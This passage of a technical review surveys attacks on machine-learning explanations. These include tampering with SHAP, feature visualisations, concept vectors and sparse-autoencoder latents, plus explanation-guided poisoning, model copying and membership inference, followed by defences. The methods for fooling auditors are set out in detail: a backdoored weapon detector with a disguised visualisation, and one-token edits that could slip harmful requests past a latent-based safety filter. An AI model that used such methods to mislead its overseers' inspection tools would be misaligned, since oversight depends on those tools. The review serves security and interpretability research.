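The same table also supports the marginal version, because the first model never uses B, yet the conditional version gives B half the credit. This is worse for an honest company whose model uses only income. If income closely follows race, the conditional explanation will give race a share of the blame. In the audit that Laberge and colleagues describe, the dispute is over whether the model uses the protected feature itself or something related to it. To find out, the auditor has to separate features that normally occur together, which means querying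 the model about unusual or impossible people, and those are the queries that an attacker can answer dishonestly.

Behaviour on unusual inputs can also matter later, because the two models will start to make different decisions if a change in the population means A and B no longer agree. The marginal version gives some warning of this, provided the owner hasn't tampered with the answers.

The conflict is less severe when features are related but not identical. Suppose A and B differ for one person in 100, split evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional version then gives A 0.255 and B 0.245 for the first model, and the reverse for the altered model. The owner gains almost nothing by changing those people's decisions, whereas under the marginal version the same change moves all the credit from A to B. The conditional version should work even better against Slack's attack, because the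 invented features had no relationship to race and so could not share its credit.

Conditional averages can be hard to estimate when there are many features, because few or no real records may match a given combination. The estimates then depend on another model, which can be wrong or which an attacker may try to influence. Using conditional averages to avoid unrealistic queries may also make an explanation more sensitive to the data sample. In experiments on plots of how single features affect predictions, *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) found that marginal versions were on average more robust to altered data than conditional ones, though the experiments did not test SHAP.

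Both versions are called SHAP. Laberge and colleagues observe that most methods in the SHAP library are marginal, while *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) defines SHAP values with the conditional formula. An auditor who reads that a protected feature has a SHAP value of zero therefore needs to know which version produced it.

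## Attacks on explanations of a model's internal concepts

The attacks described so far all target explanations of a model's predictions. Researchers also try to explain what a model's internal parts represent. For example, one unit in an image classifier might respond to fur and another to wheels. An auditor who knew what these parts represent could notice that a model had learned something dangerous before it made a bad decision. Three common methods each rely on something an attacker might influence: artificial images, a set of example pictures, or a second network that translates the model's internal activity.

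### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation creates a picture that strongly activates one unit. The software starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation, the number the unit outputs. For a unit that detects feathers, the picture should be full of feathery textures.

The images along the way look nothing like photographs. They are off-distribution points, like most of LIME's queries, so a model's owner can treat them differently from real inputs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, did this by adding a "fooling circuit" to an ImageNet classifier called Inception-V1. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. The circuit adds a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and a new unit $A$. In simplified form,

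$$A = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) + \text{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big),$$

where $k$ is a very large number. For a photograph, the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During visualisation, the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The user therefore sees a doughnut, although the unit responds to feathers in real photographs.

The team replaced the visualisations of the entire last layer in this way, and could make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because $E$ occasionally misclassifies a photograph as synthetic. A second version needs no classifier and instead adds units that stay inactive for photographs and switch on only at the much higher activations that visualisation produces. With this version, all 512 units in one layer of another network gave nearly the same picture, and accuracy did not change.

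Anyone who inspects the network's architecture could find these extra parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, leave the architecture alone and retrain the existing weights. Between the usual starting noise $q$ and a target image $q^t$ of the attacker's choice, they train the unit's activation to follow

$$f^*(q) = C - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|q^t - q\|^2,$$

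where $C$ and $\gamma$ are constants. This is a smooth hill with the target image at the top. If the software takes steps of size $\epsilon$, each one multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \epsilon\gamma$. With $\epsilon\gamma = 0.1$, fifty steps leave about 0.5% of the distance. A second training term keeps the activations for real images close to their original values.

The proof covers only a plain search. Practical software also shifts and rotates the image between steps, and the attack was less precise against it. When the team tried to replace a wolf spider with a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball, the picture showed the dog's eyes and fur and the green of the ball, but not the whole scene. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. With a plain search on small images, the copies were almost perfect in large networks, which lost 2 to 5 percentage points of accuracy. The narrowest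 networks lost 30 to 51 points, which a buyer would likely notice.

Bareeva and colleagues also built a weapon detector that classified assault rifles as harmless. A visualisation of the detector's internal direction for rifles originally showed a rifle, which could have led an auditor to the flaw. After the attack, it showed a penguin, while the detector still recognised 98.0% of other weapons, compared with 99.3% before. The detector misclassified all photographs of rifles, so an auditor who tested a few would have found the flaw without the visualisation, which matters most to auditors who don't know what to test.

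That auditor can also look up which real photographs activate the direction most. In the rifle case, about 91 of the top 100 photographs stayed the same after the attack, and none showed a penguin. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 stayed the same, although a photograph of a Dalmatian ranked first. This check works only if the auditor's collection includes photographs of rifles. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that other researchers have manipulated the top photographs.

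In these attacks, the unit's response to photographs hardly changes, so the explanation is mainly at fault. But visualisations have a related problem even in an unaltered network. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activity caused by a visualisation of a class, such as "cat", with the activity caused by photographs of the same class. In the first two-thirds of Inception-V1's layers, the two patterns of activity were about as dissimilar as those caused by photographs of unrelated classes. They became more similar only in the last third.

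Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can learn from a visualisation, which at best finds the input that activates a unit most. Two networks can share that input, and the input that activates the unit least, yet respond very differently to everything else. Without further knowledge of the network, no method of predicting the unit's activation from these two inputs can guarantee better results than always guessing halfway between the lowest and highest activation. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that visualisations usually mislead. The researchers recommend them for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it, and concede that the attack scenario "may rarely be plausible".

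### Concept vectors

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how much a human concept, such as stripes, matters to a class, such as zebras. The user collects pictures of stripes and some random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart by their activations in one layer of the model. The direction that separates the two groups is the concept vector $v$. For a picture $x$ of a zebra, the method then computes

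$$S = \nabla h_{\text{zebra}}\big(f_\ell(x)\big) \cdot v,$$

where $f_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $h_{\text{zebra}}$ is the rest of the network, which turns that activation into a score for "zebra". A positive $S$ means that making the activation more "striped" raises the score. TCAV averages this over many zebra pictures.

Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attack the pictures of stripes. They alter each one to solve

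$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \|f_\ell(x + \delta) - \mu\|,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation of unrelated pictures. No pixel may change by more than 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. In four layers of Inception-V1, the original scores for stripes were between 0.66 and 0.90. After the attack they were between 0.17 and 0.44, even when the attacker had optimised the pictures for a different layer.

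The attack can also make an irrelevant concept seem important. When the researchers altered pictures of corgis so that their activations resembled those of honeycomb textures, "corgi" appeared to be important for recognising honeycombs. The attacker does not need the exact model being explained. Pictures altered for Inception-V1 also lowered the apparent importance of stripes in two networks with different designs, in all but one of the layers shown.

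Brown and Kvinge add that random noise in the example pictures also changes the scores, and conclude that concept-based methods are brittle even without an attacker. Their zebra results only modestly support this, since noise cut the score from 0.90 to 0.62 in one layer but by at most 0.08 in the other three.

The attack doesn't change the model or the zebra pictures, so the predictions stay the same. TCAV correctly measures the direction that the altered pictures define, but the explanation relies on the false assumption that the model detects stripes in any picture that looks striped to a person. A user who collects fresh pictures would avoid the attack. The danger is greater when many people reuse a small shared collection, which is why Brown and Kvinge call the example pictures a single point of failure.

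### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list, $h$, as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$z = \phi(Wh + b).$$

$W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\phi$ sets most of the results to zero. Each entry in $z$ is called a latent, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it. They use the active latents as a list of the concepts present in the model at that moment.

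In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how easily an attacker could change this list. They used three language models (Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B) with autoencoders trained by other researchers. The texts were harmful requests, news headlines, film reviews and sentences about art, mostly between 5 and 30 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The attacker could replace or add only one token, and used the model's gradients to find the best choice.

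One token was typically enough to cut the overlap with the original list of active latents to 20–30%. Attacks that aimed for the latents of an unrelated text nearly doubled the overlap with them. For example, changing "Federated sales decline in August" to "Federated defenses decline in August" raised the overlap with a headline about a runner from 27% to 61%. When the team tried to switch individual latents on or off, it usually succeeded with more than 60% of them. The main exception was latents that the original text barely activated, perhaps because many of those never activate for any text.

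These figures average over attacks on every position in the text, so an attacker who chose the best position would do better. Part of the effect also occurs without an attacker. When another language model replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap fell to between 66% and 73%, but the synonyms never switched the selected individual latents on or off.

Li and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder is fragile while the language model stays stable. One problem with this conclusion is that many of the edits change the text's meaning. For example, "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" became "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views", which replaces the company's name with a programming term. They also added the words "The previous sentence is about" to each text and read the latents at the end. At that point the model is predicting the subject, so changing the subject should change the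 latents.

It is also unclear how stable the language model was. The team trained probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input, to detect one broad property of each text, such as whether a request was harmful or a headline was about business. After the attack, the probes missed this property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. But a probe uses only a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, so it can't detect changes that leave this sum the same. For example, a probe could still classify a headline as business news even if $h$ no longer encoded which company the headline was about.

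The autoencoder's only input is $h$, so the latents can't change unless the model's activations do. Showing a fault in the tool would require evidence that a small change in $h$ caused a large change in the list, which the probes don't measure. Li and colleagues even suggest that small edits "can lead to disproportionate changes in model activations" when they explain why some attacks work better in deeper layers.

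The evidence on the model's output is weaker still. The team read the model's summaries of the original and edited texts, which sometimes differed but rarely mentioned the inserted token. This informal check does not establish that the output stayed the same while the reported concepts changed.

### Separating the tool from the model

Two studies from 2026 come closer to identifying the cause of this fragility, although neither involves an attacker. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines autoencoders that keep only the $k$ highest-scoring latents. As with the gradient of the max function, a tiny change can swap two latents with nearly equal scores, so the list of concepts changes although the model has barely changed.

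Huang and colleagues compared texts with their paraphrases, mainly on GPT-2. The latents closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94% of cases, and those furthest above it in 0.6%. Rare latents, which activate for 0.5% to 5% of inputs, were the least stable. When they raised $k$ from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare latent stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7% on average, even though the autoencoder reproduced the model's activations more accurately. Dictionary size made little difference.

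This is good evidence that the selection rule causes part of the instability, and a repair supports the same conclusion. The team trained the autoencoder to keep a text's active latents ranked above their closest rivals when the text was paraphrased. On texts not used to design the repair, the survival rate of rare latents on GPT-2 rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy in reproducing the activations. However, nearly half of the rare latents remained unstable. The survival rate rose by only 1.7 points on a Qwen model and fell slightly on Gemma-2-9B.

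Autoencoders without a fixed $k$ are unstable too, so the selection rule cannot be the only cause. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added compatible adjectives to nouns, such as "yellow" to "shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the noun's latents should mostly stay active. But adding an adjective typically switched off 20% to 60% of those latents, in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

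Bolik and colleagues applied the same autoencoder to earlier layers to find out where the missing latents had gone. For the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of the lost latents appeared in earlier layers. The model may therefore have already used that information, which would be missed by applying an autoencoder to only one layer. But this explains few of the losses in the early layers and only part of those elsewhere. The test is also valid only if an autoencoder trained on one layer gives meaningful results on another.

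Another concern, for vision models, is whether latents respond when the concept itself changes. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared latents with human-labelled concepts, then changed specific attributes of the images. Larger dictionaries sometimes matched these changes less well. This doesn't contradict the finding that dictionary size hardly mattered on GPT-2, because a latent can respond consistently to every paraphrase and still have the wrong label.

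Li and colleagues warn that a user could exploit such weaknesses to get a harmful request past a safety filter that relies on latents. They did not test such a filter, and their search for the best token used the weights of both the language model and the autoencoder. Edits designed for one model still worked on others, but less well. The probes still detected nearly all the harmful requests after the edits, so a filter that read the model's activations directly might have caught them. But the attacker had not tried to fool the probes, and an attack aimed at them could do better.

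## How attackers use accurate explanations against a model

An accurate explanation can also help an attacker, because it shows which changes to an input would alter the output, and often by how much. The attacker can use this information to evade the model, copy it, or learn about the people whose data it has processed.

### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means changing an input so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Suppose a malware classifier examines 2,351 features of a file, and an attacker can only submit files and read their scores. Changing the features one at a time to see which ones matter would take 2,352 queries, including one for the original file. A single input gradient provides the same information. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Quan and colleagues for the general point that feature-importance explanations can reduce the number of queries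 an evasion attack needs.

Explanations can also guide an attacker who poisons the training data. Security companies often get training files from platforms where anyone can submit a file and existing antivirus engines label it. An attacker can therefore supply files but can't choose their labels. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack designed for this situation. The attacker adds a trigger, which is a combination of feature values, to harmless files and submits them. The antivirus engines correctly label the files harmless, and a classifier trained on them learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software. The attacker then adds the same trigger to malware.

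The trigger must outweigh everything suspicious about the malware, and attackers can use SHAP to find one that does. SHAP gives a feature a positive value if it pushed the classifier towards "malware" and a negative value if it pushed towards "harmless". Severi and colleagues used these values in two ways. One method picks the features with the largest total influence in either direction, then gives them values that are rare or that barely affect the classifier, so the poisoned files face little competing evidence. The other picks the feature that points most strongly to harmless software, chooses a value common among harmless files, discards every file without that value, and repeats these steps on the remaining files to build up the trigger. Real harmless files already contain the resulting combination, which makes the trigger harder to spot.

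The main target was a classifier made of decision trees, trained on 600,000 Windows files. When the attacker poisoned 1% of the training data with an eight-feature trigger, the classifier detected less than 3% of the malware that carried the trigger. The unpoisoned classifier had detected all of these files. When the attacker poisoned only 0.25% of the data, the classifier missed more than half of them. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average, so routine tests would not reveal the attack. A neural network was harder to poison, and the attacker needed a 32-feature trigger to cut detection to about 5%.

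These attackers could change any feature, which is unrealistic because many features are hashes that nobody can set directly, and others depend on each other. Severi and colleagues found only 17 that their software could reliably edit in any Windows file. An attacker who was limited to those 17 and estimated SHAP values from queries alone cut detection to about 45% by poisoning 1% of the data. Poisoning even 1% would be difficult in practice, because commercial products train on tens or hundreds of millions of files, so the attacker would need at least 100,000 poisoned files.

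A vendor can't stop this attack by keeping explanations private, because the attacker computes them. When the attacker used SHAP values from a different model, with no restriction on features, the decision-tree classifier's detection rate still fell by about 82 percentage points.

### Copying a model

Model extraction is simplest for a linear model, such as the lender's formula $3x_1 + 0.5x_2$. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so one explanation gives the attacker 3 and 0.5. If the service also returns the refused applicant's score of 5, the attacker can subtract $0.5 \times 10$ and see that the formula has no constant term. The copy is now exact. (A tool that shows only absolute values hides the signs, so the attacker needs a few more queries.)

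Without explanations, the attacker would need three scores to solve for two weights and a constant, or $d+1$ scores for $d$ features. A service that returned only "approved" or "refused" would reveal at most one bit per query, so the attacker would have to narrow down the weights gradually.

Neural networks take more work, but the same idea applies. Consider a network with one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU units:

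$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{h} a_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_j^\top x + b_j), \qquad \nabla f(x) = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} a_j w_j.$$

As in the max function, the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. These jumps make gradient explanations easy to manipulate, and they also make the model easy to copy. Each jump equals $a_j w_j$, apart from its sign, so an attacker who compares the gradients on both sides learns the weights of one unit and can repeat this for the others.

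*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) proves that an algorithm can learn such a network from gradients, with a number of queries that doesn't depend on the number of input features. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, September 2026), a review of 25 studies, reports that under certain independence assumptions, the number of gradient queries grows in proportion to $h \log h$, while learning from labels takes at least on the order of $dh$ queries, where $h$ is the number of hidden units and $d$ is the number of input features. For 100 hidden units and 3,072 inputs, ignoring constant factors, that means several hundred queries instead of about 300,000.

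Gradients gave a similar advantage in the experiments. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a copied network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. Each gradient gives the attacker more information than a label, because it contains a number for each of the image's 784 pixels. But services limit and charge for queries, so the attacker still benefits from needing fewer. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold, at a lower target accuracy.

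An attacker with no suitable images can generate artificial ones, but this takes far more queries. In one such attack, MEGEX, gradients cut the queries needed to reach 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 20 million to 2.5 million, which most services would still notice.

Counterfactuals instead reveal where a model's decision changes. The refused applicant's two options, four more months in the job or another 2 thousand in savings, correspond to the points $(\tfrac13, 10)$ and $(0, 12)$. Both lie on the line that separates approval from refusal, and two points determine a line, so anyone who receives both suggestions can work out the lender's decision about every other applicant without seeing a score.

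For more complicated models, the attacker trains a surrogate on a set of inputs and their counterfactuals. Oksuz and colleagues review work by Aïvodji and colleagues in which the surrogate's predictions matched the original model's in about 93% of cases after 1,000 queries on census data. The attacker knew only the distribution of each individual feature. Giving users several different counterfactuals helps them find a practical option, but it also made the model easier to copy.

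Later attacks improved on this. Ordinary counterfactuals lie just beyond the boundary on one side, which can shift the surrogate's boundary. An attack called DualCF also requests the counterfactual of each counterfactual, which gives it points on both sides. Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees and random forests exactly, but Magara and colleagues point out that this attack only works if the service returns the nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker specifies, and deployed services rarely do.

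### How much the explanation adds

A successful attack that uses explanations might have succeeded without them. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define marginal leakage, the attacker's success with the explanation minus the success without it:

$$\Delta_{\text{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q).$$

$M$ measures the success of attack $A$, $o$ is the model's prediction, $e$ is the explanation, $K$ is what the attacker already knows, and $Q$ is the number of queries allowed. Everything except the explanation must stay the same. Many studies violate this condition by introducing a better search method along with the explanation.

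Magara and colleagues applied this kind of test to an existing attack, AUTOLYCUS, in November 2026. AUTOLYCUS copies models of tabular data using explanations from LIME or SHAP. It starts from a few records, finds which features matter most for each, changes those features slightly and queries the model with the changed records. LIME divides continuous features into ranges, such as ages 28 to 37, so when the attack uses LIME, it places its next queries just outside the edges of the range.

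To test whether the feature ranking helped, the team replaced it with a random choice and left the rest of the attack unchanged. Across 30 combinations of dataset and model, choosing features by SHAP instead of at random changed the copy's agreement with the original by an average of −0.16 percentage points (95% interval: −1.77 to +1.35). For LIME, the average was −0.64 points. The ranking helped in some cases and hurt in others, by as much as 15 points, but gave no systematic advantage.

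The range edges raised agreement by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 points on a dataset about crops. But by default, LIME places these edges at the quartiles of its background data, so they contain no information about the model, and an attacker with similar data can calculate them. In the 12 combinations where the edges had clearly helped, the attacker's own edges worked as well as the service's, with agreement 0.7 points higher on average. On the crop data, one record per class was enough for two of the models tested.

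Marginal leakage therefore depends on what the attacker already knows as well as on the explanation. An explanation that is useless to a well-informed attacker can still be valuable to a poorly informed one. When the team gave the attacker records from only 6 of the 17 crops, or 4 of the 10 digits in another dataset, the service's edges were better in all eight combinations tested, by an average of 5.4 points.

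Magara and colleagues then built an attack that never requests an explanation. On datasets with continuous features, it beat AUTOLYCUS by about 7 points. The new attack also searches for the decision boundary in a way that AUTOLYCUS does not, so this gap doesn't measure marginal leakage. A simpler version, which gives a fairer comparison, kept AUTOLYCUS's search but used random features and the attacker's own edges. It performed about as well as AUTOLYCUS.

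These findings cover default versions of LIME and SHAP, fairly simple models, and attackers who see probabilities and know what type of model they are copying. They don't contradict the results for gradients, which contain the model's weights or something close to them. Explanations of images can also help attackers copy a model. In one study with a fairly clean comparison, training the copy to match the original's explanations as well as its predictions raised accuracy by 1.3 points on MNIST and 9.3 points on CIFAR-10.

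### Identifying training records

Membership inference is a threat when someone's presence in the training data is itself sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on cancer patients, confirming that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, especially those they have partly memorised.

In logistic regression, gradient explanations shrink as the model becomes more confident. The model turns a linear score into a probability $p$, and the gradient of $p$ with respect to the input is $p(1-p)\,w$, where $w$ is the list of weights. When $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.99, $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.24 to about 0.01, so the scores in the explanation shrink by a factor of about 24 and their variance by a factor of nearly 600. Shokri, Strobel and Zick used this signal in 2021, treating records whose explanations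 had low variance as likely members of the training set.

In the logistic example, the signal helps an attacker only if the service withholds probabilities, because the probability determines how much the gradient shrinks. More complicated models may reveal more, but the example shows why an attack on explanations needs to be compared with an attack on predictions.

Average accuracy can also be a misleading measure of the danger. An attack that is slightly better than guessing about everyone is less worrying than one that identifies a few people with near certainty. Researchers therefore measure what share of members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members. Random guessing would identify 0.1% of members. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack by Shokri and his co-authors identified between 0.1% and 0.6% of members across three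 image datasets and seven explanation methods.

Attackers can also use the distance to a counterfactual to infer who was in the training data. If the model is more confident about these members, they should lie further from the decision boundary and need larger changes to reverse the decision. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on several datasets. In their best-known result, on credit data, the attack identified 5.1% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. Several attacks on census and diabetes data did little better than chance.

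Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, published a version in November 2026 that needs just one query for each person. It also works with LIME, by calculating the distance from the record to the boundary of LIME's linear formula:

$$d = \frac{|e^\top \phi(x) + b - 0.5|}{\|e\|_2}.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the record in LIME's scaled form, $e$ is the list of coefficients, $b$ is the constant term, and 0.5 is the probability at which the decision changes. Shokri and his co-authors had found no useful membership signal in LIME, but they looked at statistics of the explanation, such as its variance, not this distance.

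The attacker first needs a small set of records already known to be in or out of the training data, either from a leak or because the attacker contributed some of the data. About 30 records were enough for LIME, and 20 to 30 members plus as many non-members were enough for counterfactuals. The attacker uses these records to choose a threshold and to check whether members have larger or smaller distances, which varies. The table shows the share of records the attack then classified correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. The three counterfactual methods differ in how they search for counterfactuals.

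| Explanation | Shopping records | Location records | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 85% | 71% | 64% |
| NICE (starts from a similar record) | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| Wachter (optimises step by step) | 92% | 80% | 76% |
| Growing Spheres (samples outwards) | 95% | 80% | 82% |

On a fourth dataset, of census records, the three counterfactual attacks scored between 49% and 51%. That model had only 14 features and performed equally well on training and new data, so it had probably memorised little. The distances also overlapped heavily for a version of the shopping model that generalised better. The high figures in the table therefore apply to models that behave noticeably differently on training data than on new data. They also don't measure how many members an attacker could identify with few false alarms.

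Even a failed explanation can help an attacker infer whether a record was in the training set. On the hospital data, the Growing Spheres search found a valid counterfactual for 96% of records outside the training set but only 78% of records in it, probably because the training records lay too far from the decision boundary.

An attacker without explanations can measure the same distance by repeatedly altering a record until the label changes. Hamdache and colleagues note that an earlier attack needed about 2,500 queries per record to do this well. Much of the explanation's benefit to the attacker is that it reduces the number of queries needed, as it did for model extraction.

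Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Explanations Leak*. They trained shadow models, which imitate the target but are trained on data the attacker knows, and used them to learn how to recognize members of a training set. On recordings of brain activity, access to counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. Precision, the share of suspected members who really were members, stayed at about 70%, so the attacker found more members without becoming more certain about any of them.

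A third approach uses the explanation to decide what to test. Liu and colleagues gradually altered the pixels that an explanation marked as most or least important, and recorded how the model's confidence fell. Members of the training set and non-members produced different patterns. On CIFAR-100, this identified 2.2% to 3.7% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. But the attack still clearly beat older methods when the team altered regions of the image without using an explanation, so part of the improvement came from making many queries.

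Ben Hmida and colleagues report the highest figures. Their attack on integrated gradients identified 44% of members in a traffic-sign dataset, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. But several of their choices favoured the attacker. In the main experiments, they trained the shadow model on part of the target's training data and reported the best of 20 runs. The attack also learned to recognise non-members from data with a different distribution, so it may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart. When they used the same distribution for members and non-members on CIFAR-10, the attack identified at most 0.5% of members. When they trained the shadow model on separate data, the attack still identified 0.9% to 9% of members on CIFAR-10, depending on the explanation method.

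### Reconstructing the person behind a report

Explanations can also reveal the data of the person who receives them, even if that person's record was never in the training data. For a linear model, SHAP gives each feature the value

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_i = \bar{x}_i + \frac{\phi_i}{w_i},$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the feature's average in the background data. In the earlier example, the refused applicant's report gave job tenure −6 and savings +1, compared with people who averaged two years in the job and 8 thousand in savings. An attacker who knows the weights and averages can calculate $2 - 6/3 = 0$ years and $8 + 1/0.5 = 10$ thousand. The report contains no personal details, but it reveals both of them exactly.

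Toma and Kikuchi showed that this exact reconstruction works for linear regression when the Shapley values are exact. Real services often use more complicated models and approximate values, so Luo and colleagues used a statistical version. Their attacker submits many invented records to a service, learns how the inputs relate to the explanations, and uses that relationship to estimate someone else's inputs from a report about them. They demonstrated the attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable. The attacker also recovered important features more accurately than unimportant ones, perhaps because the formula divides any error in $\phi_i$ by the feature's weight, so the error matters less when the weight is large.

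Leaving a sensitive attribute out of a model's inputs doesn't fully protect it. Duddu and Boutet trained a classifier to guess attributes such as race and sex from a model's explanations. It worked even when the model had never received those attributes, because other features were related to them. Guesses based on explanations alone were better than guesses based on predictions alone. Zhao and colleagues found that a heat map helped to reconstruct the original picture, since it preserves some of the picture's layout.

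### Five ways of obtaining an explanation

These attackers get explanations from different sources. A bank needs different countermeasures against an applicant who queries it and a thief who steals another customer's report, although researchers may describe both as having "black-box" access. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways attackers can get explanations.

| Route | How the attacker gets the explanation | Controls that may help |
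|---|---|---|
| Released by the target | The service returns it in answer to the attacker's query | Less detailed explanations, query limits |
| Derived by the attacker | The attacker computes it from predictions or from a surrogate | Limits on predictions |
| Secondary disclosure | Someone shares, leaks or steals another person's report | Access control, encryption, early deletion |
| Privileged access | An insider takes it from training or debugging tools | Restricted access to models and training data |
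| Released global artefact | The owner publishes a simple surrogate of the whole model | Privacy tests before publication |

Severi's poisoning attack takes the second route. Luo's attack combines the first and third, because the attacker learns from ordinary queries and then needs another person's report. A published surrogate remains a risk because the owner can't withdraw every copy. Naretto and colleagues found that such a surrogate can reveal more about which records were in the training data than the original model does.

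### What the defences protect and what they cost

**Differential privacy** offers the strongest guarantee for training data. It limits how much any single record can affect the result of training:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

$D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ by one record, $M$ is the training procedure, $S$ is any set of possible results, and $\delta$ is a very small number. A lower $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. If members and non-members are equally common and $\delta$ is negligible, no attacker can guess membership correctly more than $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ of the time. This limit is 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 95% for $\varepsilon = 3$. For $\varepsilon = 10$, it is over 99.9%, so any protection in practice comes from actual attacks being weaker than the limit allows.

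The usual method limits each record's influence on every training step and adds noise, which makes the model less accurate. In the experiments by Ezzeddine and colleagues, accuracy on the brain recordings fell from 96% to 90% with $\varepsilon = 10$ and to 82% with $\varepsilon = 1$. On a dataset for locating people indoors from Wi-Fi signals, it fell from 100% to 86% and 40%, respectively.

An explanation computed only from a private model keeps the guarantee. But many explanation methods also use data directly, which the model's guarantee doesn't cover. This may be why counterfactuals weakened the protection in the same experiments, where the counterfactual method had access to the training set. With $\varepsilon = 3$, the attack's accuracy on the brain recordings rose from 27% without counterfactuals to 79% with them. The real increase is smaller than it looks, because an attacker who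 is wrong 73% of the time on a yes-or-no question could reverse every answer and be right 73% of the time.

Private training also does little for the person who receives a report, whose record may not be in the training set. In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) tested defences against an attacker who infers sensitive attributes from explanations. Differentially private training reduced the attack's success in only 44% of cases. It also lowered accuracy on census data from 85% to about 76%, even at the weakest setting tested. Training on synthetic data helped in 48% of cases.

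**Noise added to the explanations** worked much better in the same study. It reduced the attack's success by up to 49%, often to nearly the level of guessing. Only 9 of the 128 attacks on noisy explanations became more successful. (The paper states that 93% of all 352 attacks became weaker, but this figure fits only those 128.) Adding noise doesn't change the model's predictions, but an attacker who can request many explanations of the same input may be able to average the noise away. Noise of a fixed size also hides important features least, as explained above.

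Noise also has to remove the information that a particular attack uses. In one image study reviewed by Oksuz and colleagues, altering the explanations changed the accuracy of the copied model by at most 0.65 percentage points. Another defence, MemGuard, disguises a model's confidence scores but not its explanations, and Liu's membership attack remained effective against it.

**Coarser explanations** give an attacker less detail. Ben Hmida and colleagues searched for settings of 15 explanation methods that reduce membership leakage, such as dividing an image into fewer segments for LIME and SHAP. For methods without suitable settings, they limited extreme scores, set weak ones to zero, and added noise. The table shows the share of members their attack identified in the traffic-sign data at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

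| Explanation method | Default settings | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.5% | 15.9% |
| SHAP | 28.8% | 0.3% |
| LIME | 21.5% | 0.1% |
| Input gradient | 5.8% | 0.0% |

The team reports 46.5% to 95% less leakage, with an average loss of explanation quality of at most 3.3%. Some methods lost more, including one that lost 8.4% on CIFAR-100. The model itself stays the same, whereas differentially private training reduced its performance by 2.5% to 10% in the team's tests.

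A bigger problem is how Ben Hmida and colleagues measure quality. They treat an explanation as useful if it changes little when the input changes slightly, so a heat map that was the same for every image would get a perfect score. Stability therefore can't show whether the explanations still describe the model, and it is uncertain whether the defence harms them as little as reported. The team also tested the defence with its own attack, and an attacker who knew about the defence might do better.

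**Query limits** work against attacks that need many queries. A limit of 1,000 a day would make MEGEX impractical, since its 2.5 million queries would take nearly seven years. It would not stop someone who needs only ten gradients to copy a digit classifier or two counterfactuals to work out the lender's rule. Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts. XposedMIA is particularly hard to catch with query limits because, after the initial calibration, the attacker sends only one query about each person, as an ordinary customer would.

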